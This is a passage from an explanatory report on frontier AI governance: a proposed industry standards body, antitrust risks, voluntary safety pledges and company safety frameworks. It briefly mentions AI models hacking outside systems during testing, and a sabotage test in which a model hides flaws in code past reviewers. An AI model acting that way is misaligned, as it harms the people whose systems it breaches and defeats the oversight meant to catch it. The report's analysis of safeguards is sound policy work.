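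Another difference is that FINRA relies on punishing violations after they happen. Fines and compensation can repair much of the damage when a broker cheats a customer, but they would be of little use after an AI-assisted pandemic. An AI body would therefore have to find most violations before a model is in use.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led AI standards body on 14 July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that AI companies would fund the body, and that it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Companies would give it their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive capabilities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would take part voluntarily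 at first, but would later have to go through the process before deploying a model in the United States.

Hassabis's second stage would have prevented companies from escaping the tests by resigning from the body, because they would have had to pass them to sell in the United States. But that stage needed the government. Within days of the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Drawing on earlier reporting, Stan (2026) recounts in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

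Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a safety standards body since before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were considering well-known figures for chief executive, and the body's name was still tentative. By early December there was no public sign of a launch.

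The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA therefore has several gaps:

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Registered under a federal statute | None; a private plan by three companies |
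| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary |
| Government oversight | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None planned |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Not reported |
| Funding | Member fees | Hassabis wanted mostly industry money; final plan not reported |
| Access | Can demand records and testimony | Not reported |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not reported |
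| Appeals | To the SEC, then federal courts | Not reported |

Like FINRA, the planned body would be funded by its industry and do some of the same tasks, but it would lack the legal powers that make FINRA membership hard to give up. As reported, the plan is closer to Responsible Care with auditors added. That could still be useful, since auditors seem to have helped with ISO 14001. But the founders should probably not describe it as a FINRA for AI until members have more to lose by leaving.

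Private contracts could provide some of the enforcement that the law does not. Each member could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if an independent panel found a serious violation. Insurers could charge non-members more, and large customers could refuse to buy models that had not passed. The Authority could also publish each company's results, although INPO's experience suggests that companies speak more openly to inspectors who keep their findings private. The three founders have not announced any of these measures.

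If Congress later gave the Authority powers like FINRA's, such as control over who may sell AI models, the need for official oversight would also return. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power without supervision.

Several important companies are missing from the reported plan. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but his company, SpaceXAI, is not among the three founders, and neither is any Chinese developer. Meta and SpaceXAI did sign the White House accord of 29 September, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*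 (Duball) describes as focused on independent audits and internal controls. They may therefore object less to audits than to a body their competitors designed. The founders could lose customers to Meta if they had to run a two-month test and Meta did not.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to delay or limit their products may break US antitrust law even if they mean well. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other cooperation, including most technical standards, under the "rule of reason", weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps competition.

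Under antitrust law, an industry body can't easily defend a limit on competition by saying it protects safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 because the law doesn't accept the argument that competition itself is harmful. An agreement between companies to slow AI down rests on a very similar argument.

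Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them under antitrust law on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, so subscribers get less for their money. Much of their case rests on Altman, Musk and Hassabis having publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public support for an idea may not amount to one. A signed charter with rules about release dates would be much better evidence of an agreement.

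According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. But free riding discourages companies from slowing down alone, and senior employees of several AI companies had acknowledged in July that they were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which antitrust law generally lets competitors do together.

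A standards body has a better chance under antitrust law if it avoids agreements about when to release models. It could specify how to test a model and publish the results, while each company decided separately when to release. The tasks reported for the Authority mostly fit this description, but a power to coordinate a slowdown, as in Hassabis's original proposal, would not. A law Congress passed in 2004 guarantees standards organisations rule-of-reason treatment and can limit the damages they pay, but it requires an open and balanced process and does not protect the companies that take part.

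Expelling a company from an industry body only works as a punishment if membership is commercially valuable, but in that case the company could sue its rivals for shutting it out of the market. To defend itself, the body would need published criteria for expulsion, an independent panel and an appeal process. It would also have to monitor who votes. In 1980, makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code, and the Supreme Court later refused to give them antitrust immunity.

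Companies can ask antitrust agencies about a plan in advance. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which say whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives advisory opinions. A favourable letter would not stop subscribers or competitors from suing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of unnamed antitrust experts. Most rejected a special exemption but thought guidance of this kind would help, and one suggested that a standard-setting organisation might work under existing law. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only selected comments, so these are a rough guide to expert opinion.

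An exemption from Congress would give more protection. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a much broader waiver that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

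FINRA's members can look to government supervision for protection from antitrust suits. Courts have sometimes held that antitrust law gives way where the SEC actively regulates the same conduct, because a firm should not be sued for following rules that a public agency approved. When the AI companies lost federal oversight, they lost this possible defense, and their industry body lost a source of authority over its members.

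### Arguments over the plan

Defenders of the Authority can argue that a strong federal regulator is not a realistic alternative for now, since the White House failed to agree even on overseeing an industry body. Hassabis has argued that testing on this scale needs expensive computing and highly paid specialists, and that most of the money would probably have to come from industry. There is also some precedent in FINRA, whose predecessor grew out of a brokers' group that spent a few years without legal powers before Congress passed the 1938 law. A future Congress could similarly build on a private body that had already written tests and trained inspectors.

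Critics think companies should not design the rules that restrain them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, wants mandatory standards that the government ultimately sets. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that developers have weakened safety commitments over the past year. An Authority that three developers control could also weaken its tests. Legislators might then decide they need not act because the Authority exists, which would make a temporary arrangement permanent.

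Others worry more about competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but his concern is reasonable. A $40 million test is a minor expense for Google but might be more than a small developer can afford. The Authority could reduce this problem by reserving its most expensive tests for the most capable models and basing fees on revenue.

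The dispute over independence is partly about who pays. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. It proposes that AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but should not fund the people who define what counts as safe. This division seems sensible, and it would leave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with a large bill and much less say over the pass marks. Their willingness to accept it would be a fair test of how much independence they want the Authority to have.

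## Signing a public pledge and keeping it

Until an industry body has real powers over its members, outsiders must rely mostly on what companies publicly promise. A company that ignores a guideline to test its models for dangerous capabilities has not broken its word. But if it signs a dated public pledge to run those tests, customers, journalists and its own employees can later ask whether it did, and complain if it didn't.

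A pledge can make a company more likely to be caught skipping a test, because more people are watching, and can make being caught more damaging, because breaking a promise looks worse than ignoring advice. It does little if outsiders cannot see what the company does, and it may even do harm. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a pledge can give the illusion of significant action at a company that changes nothing. Legislators who believe the company has changed have less reason to act.

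### What companies have promised

Five pledges cover most of the leading developers:

| Pledge | Signatories | Deadline | What companies agreed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | None | A report on each significant new model |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | February 2025 | A framework for managing severe risks |
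| China's AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | 17 at first | None | Information about their safety practices |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | None at signing; dates added in December | Nothing at signing; later, a roadmap for safety controls |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | None reported | Nothing specific reported |

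The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 has eight parts. Companies agreed to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, including help with weapons and the ability to self-replicate
- share information about risks with governments and each other, through a forum they would found or join
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that someone would need to run a copy of the model
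- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Some of these commitments require much more than others. Building a programme to detect spies among staff takes real work, whereas nearly any AI company could say it already supports research on society's greatest challenges.

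The scope is also narrow. The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have built one. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model. That still leaves out many products. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, it said the model was not a frontier model, and the White House wording did not clearly require a report.

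At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from more countries, including Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how it would keep risks below that point. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. This is the clearest promise to stop in any of the five pledges, but each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that set them high enough would never have to stop. The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

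In December 2024, companies including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry association with close ties to the government. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and research frontier risks. Much of this resembles the American and Seoul texts, but the companies did not commit to defining intolerable risks or saying when they would hold a model back. The signatories must also follow binding Chinese rules, which require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. Those rules mostly concern content, so the pledge covers some safety measures that the law does not.

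### Whether companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House did not say what would count as keeping the eight 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator produced 480 scores.

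The researchers then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety frameworks. They also used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored one point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents fell short or the search found none.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13%, or 4 points, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies that signed early tended to score higher.

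This does not show that joining the Forum makes companies keep their promises. Two of the 30 indicators concern a forum for sharing information, which gave members an advantage. The members also include some of the richest companies in the world, with plenty of staff to write reports.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which implies that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged only a little over half. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments, but no company could document everything it had promised on the other two.

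The overall scores don't show some of these differences. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, and each indicator counts equally. A company could publish nothing about protecting its weights and still score 90%. Someone worried about a hostile government stealing a model would learn more from the three weight security indicators than from the total.

A zero also does not mean that a company did nothing. The White House text asked for public reports on models and red-teaming, but for most of the other commitments it did not ask companies to publish evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences against spies secret, so 17% probably underestimates how many of these protections exist. Still, a company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without describing how it works.

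Conversely, a company can earn a point for a practice its documents describe, even if the practice itself is poor. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This was fairer to the companies, since each could raise its own score by publishing more, but those sources were the most likely to reveal a broken promise.

The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything. To judge that, researchers would have to know what each company would have done without it. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment, for example after six months, and say whether the commitment changed their behaviour. They also recommend more precise wording and separate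 commitments for different kinds of company, since a promise to guard model weights means little to a company that mostly builds on other people's models.

### Whether companies met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check, because a company has either published one or not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published policies by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI were among the signatories missing from the list.

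There is better evidence here that the pledge had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, but the other nine companies on the list published theirs afterwards. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as the Paris summit opened. Some companies would probably have written a framework eventually, especially with the European Union drafting its own rules for large models, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

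xAI met the deadline, but its draft applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop and said little about how the company would choose safeguards. xAI promised a revised version within three months and took about six. Neither xAI nor the companies that published nothing faced any formal penalty. The commitments did not name anyone to check compliance, so METR and other outsiders tracked it.

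Companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to be open about how they carry them out. In March 2025 Google, which had signed, released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it published a short safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its word, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The promise covers "public transparency" but sets no deadline for reporting on each model and allows exceptions for sensitive commercial information. Google's signature gave the politicians grounds to complain, but the wording was too loose to settle whether Google had broken its promise.

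### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and some news reports use that name. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that outperform people. Amazon and Microsoft signed both the 2023 and Seoul pledges but are not among the six.

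The text takes up one page. It describes "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company also ensures that its models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
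- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), companies "must" put these layers in place. Mascellino reports that the accord itself uses "should", which makes this part read more like a guideline. A later sentence is firmer, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A company that failed to hire an auditor would therefore find it hard to claim that it had only endorsed a good idea.

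The accord applies earlier in a model's development than the 2023 commitments, which concentrated on models approaching release. Several of the recent hacking incidents happened while companies were still testing their models, so controls during training fill a gap. The accord is also the first American pledge to give directors a specific job.

The accord's main weakness is that auditors would assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designed a monitoring system to catch only the crudest hacking attempts, an auditor could truthfully report that it worked as intended. The accord sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and, unlike the Seoul commitments, contains no promise to withhold a model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, but nothing in the four layers would have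 required it to do so.

The text also says the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the text does not require companies to publish the findings. Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, and the accord says it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time.

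### Reactions to the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two signatories, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, were more cautious and described the accord as a start. Amodei added that ways to address the technology's risks were still under discussion.

Some outside experts welcomed the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says the accord balances regulation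 with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. His point about safety is fair, since nobody is sure yet which controls work.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Others objected to the accord's vague language.

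Rugaber and colleagues also observe that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, had a board safety committee. The accord may therefore change little at the companies with the most developed safety programmes, so its value depends more on what it changes at the others. The accord also fits Nvidia less neatly, since it makes no allowance for a company that releases models but mainly makes chips.

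The four layers might help even at a company with its own safety programme, as one recent episode suggests. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a checking team and an outside auditor had been reporting to independent directors, executives would have found it harder to keep such a warning to themselves, though the directors would still have had to act on it.

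Pascal's objection is the hardest to answer, because the accord leaves the race between developers untouched.

### What signatories have done since

Within days of the signing, Trump announced a government task force to follow up, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted a charter in mid-October.

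On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps from a White House statement. The last column of this table covers whether anyone outside the company would know if it had missed a step.

| Deadline | Step | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company says so |
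| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Only if the company says so |

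The dates are an improvement, given what a deadline seems to have achieved after Seoul, but the steps are small. As Stan notes, no date applies to finishing the audit, so a company can meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor never completes the work. A company that only has to "aim" to hold a board meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise. The companies and the task force have also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Without that definition, each company could write its minimum standards for a different set of dangers.

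News reports disagree about how firm the dates are. LaCasse calls them binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. "Nonbinding" is more accurate, because the pledges remain voluntary and nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a date. Some pressure could come from Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force who also heads the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, which might cover some broken promises.

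### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies signed ten principles for the responsible development of AI. The principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III held two months earlier at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text.

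Developers agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern the environment, prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

These values are broad, much like the ethical principles that companies published in the late 2010s, so an outsider could not easily show that a company had not been prudent enough. The principles may still be useful as common ground, since the King described "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" before the companies signed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the occasion to argue against building fully autonomous AI that people might lose control of. If several companies specifically promised not to build such AI, that would go well beyond anything in the White House accord.

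### A checklist for judging a pledge

The record of these pledges suggests that a pledge should state who must act, what they must do, by when, what evidence they will show and what happens if they fail. The table applies these five criteria to the 2023 commitment on model weights and the 2026 commitment on outside auditors, including the date that companies added in December.

| Question | 2023: protect model weights | 2026: use an external auditor |
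|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each signatory, but no named person or team | Each signatory, but no named person or team |
| Action | Limit access to staff who need it; set up a "robust" programme against insider threats | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether controls work as intended |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2026 to hire; none for finishing an audit |
| Evidence | None required | None required |
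| Consequence | None | None announced |

The 2023 clause is fairly clear about access, since a company could list the people who can reach its weights and compare the list with those people's jobs. "Robust" is much harder to check. The larger problem is that the company does not have to show anyone the list, so Wang and colleagues found almost nothing to score.

The 2026 clause is better on timing. Outsiders will probably be able to find out whether most of the six companies have hired auditors, because a company that has hired one has good reason to announce it. They may learn much less about the audits themselves. "Independent" also needs a definition, since an auditor that earns most of its income from one AI company may be reluctant to criticise it.

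The Seoul promise to publish a framework meets four of the five tests and lacks only a penalty for breaking it. About 60% of signatories had kept it a month after the deadline. This is only one case, but it suggests that a clear and visible promise can get many companies to act without a penalty, and that some will still ignore it.

A company could fill the gaps in the auditor clause by itself. It might promise the following:

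> By 30 June 2027 we will publish a summary, written by our external auditor, of which safety controls the auditor tested and which failed. If we miss this date, we will release no new frontier model until the summary is public.

The company could still break this promise, but everyone would know on 1 July. Breaking it would also be expensive enough to matter, so few companies are likely to make such a promise unless their competitors do too.

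The checklist does not measure whether a promise is worth making. A company's promise to publish a blog post about safety by Friday, or donate $1,000 if it failed, would pass all five tests. Anyone using the checklist should also ask whether the company was already doing what it promised and whether the action would reduce a serious risk. The commitment to protect model weights scores badly on the checklist, but it addresses a greater danger than many promises that are easier to verify.

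## Turning outside guidance into company policy

A promise to test models for dangerous capabilities has little effect until a company writes it into the rules its engineers follow. For the most severe risks, developers put those rules in a frontier safety framework. Companies can revise their own frameworks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so since the start of 2025.

### Adopting a practice step by step

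Suppose a developer wants to act on the AI Security Institute's warning that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The details are invented, but most companies would need to take similar steps.

1. **Compare current practice with the guideline.** The company finds that it tests each model two weeks before public release. By then its own researchers have been using the model to write and run code for two months.
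2. **Write the rule.** No model may run code on the company's research computers without a person approving each step until the safety team has tested it for sabotage.
3. **Set a threshold and the safeguard it triggers.** Testers tell the model to hide a flaw in each of 100 programs. If human reviewers miss even one, researchers may use the model only with a second system checking its code.
4. **Name an owner.** The head of computing infrastructure is a better choice than the head of research, who wants the model as soon as possible.
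5. **Fix the evidence.** The owner keeps the 100 programs, the reviewers' verdicts and a signed decision.
6. **Place a checkpoint in the schedule.** The software that gives staff access to new models refuses to do so until the signed decision is on file.

The last step probably matters most, because a busy team could otherwise forget the test. With that step in place, someone would have to override the access system to skip the test, and doing so would leave a record.

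The threshold also needs a safety margin. Even if reviewers catch all 100 flaws, the model's true success rate could still be about 3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. That may be too high for a model that will write thousands of programs a day. The company could run a larger test or require the second system anyway until it has more evidence.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

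A framework applies these steps to a short list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. For cyberattacks, a tier 1 model gives a hacker about as much help as public resources do, or some technical assistance with known methods. A tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

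Testers then estimate which tier a model has reached. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it must record why and what could invalidate its reasoning. That record could give staff a reason to reopen the decision when circumstances change.

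Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have similar parts but define them differently. The table compares how each framework addresses AI that speeds up AI research, a risk all three companies cover. The entries describe the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Framework | Threshold | Required response | Who decides | How the policy changes |
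|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High: the model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: among other triggers, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership decides after the group's recommendation; yearly review |
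| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Tier 3: the model beats top experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods without reliable monitoring | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable | As above; the Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes | Legal staff manage updates; two boards see major changes, which OpenAI publishes within 30 days |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Planned security, monitoring and testing work; no automatic pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases | Board approves after consulting the trust; Anthropic publishes by the effective date |
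| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could fully automate a Google AI research team | Matching security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies | Google reviews and revises it periodically |

If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have passed its threshold, but OpenAI would still be short of the fivefold acceleration in its Critical definition. However, OpenAI's policy requires a halt to development at that higher threshold, and Anthropic's does not. A strict response may constrain a company less than it appears to if the threshold is distant, and an early threshold may do little if the response is mild.

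### How Anthropic met its acceleration threshold

Anthropic applied this part of its framework on 10 November 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and disclosed in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second, which Anthropic relied on, is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, and it has several conditions:

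- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even faster progress.

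Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. The policy gives an example in which a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year. Together, these produce a ninefold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain in two, so the company would need a gain of about 81-fold in a single year. If AI helped researchers make their algorithms six times as efficient instead of three, the yearly gain would be 18-fold, equal to about 1.3 years of normal progress and well short of the threshold.

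In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, though METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's view then changed across three versions of its share filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

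A forecast makes sense for this risk because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old. A company that waited for those scores would prepare too late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. As Zinner notes, the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration that Anthropic expects.

It is also unclear whether the November decision triggered some of the policy's strongest duties. These duties, which include a full external review whenever Anthropic removes important information from a public risk report, apply only when a particular model is "highly capable", meaning that the model itself crosses the threshold. In documentation dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two judgments do not conflict,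 because the November decision was about the company's overall pace rather than a single model.

#### What the policy required

Anthropic had published a plan for this threshold. The company would complete ambitious security research projects, record all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those records for threats, including threats from its own models. It would also systematically assess its models' tendencies, become better than its paid outside testers at breaking its own safeguards, and report on all of this with external review.

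Anthropic had started some of this work before November, and had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal for breaking safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal itself and judged whether it had been met. The company built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of its rewards programme for outsiders, in tests of safeguards against biological weapons.

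The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything, but it does promise delays in two situations: if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. The first is unlikely to apply because OpenAI and Google are close behind. The second depends on competitors convincing Anthropic that their safety measures are strong.

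Anthropic would have faced a harder choice under the version in force a year earlier, when a similar threshold required security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states. The current policy includes security of about that strength only as an industry-wide recommendation, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

#### What followed

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still working out the implications of meeting the threshold. On 30 November its chief executive announced several steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training.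 Amodei set the waiting period he had proposed at 14 days for Anthropic.

These steps came less than three weeks after the filing, but neither news report links them to the threshold. They go beyond what the policy required, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December, so the company can drop them without amending its policy. Amodei hopes, however, to formalise them over time.

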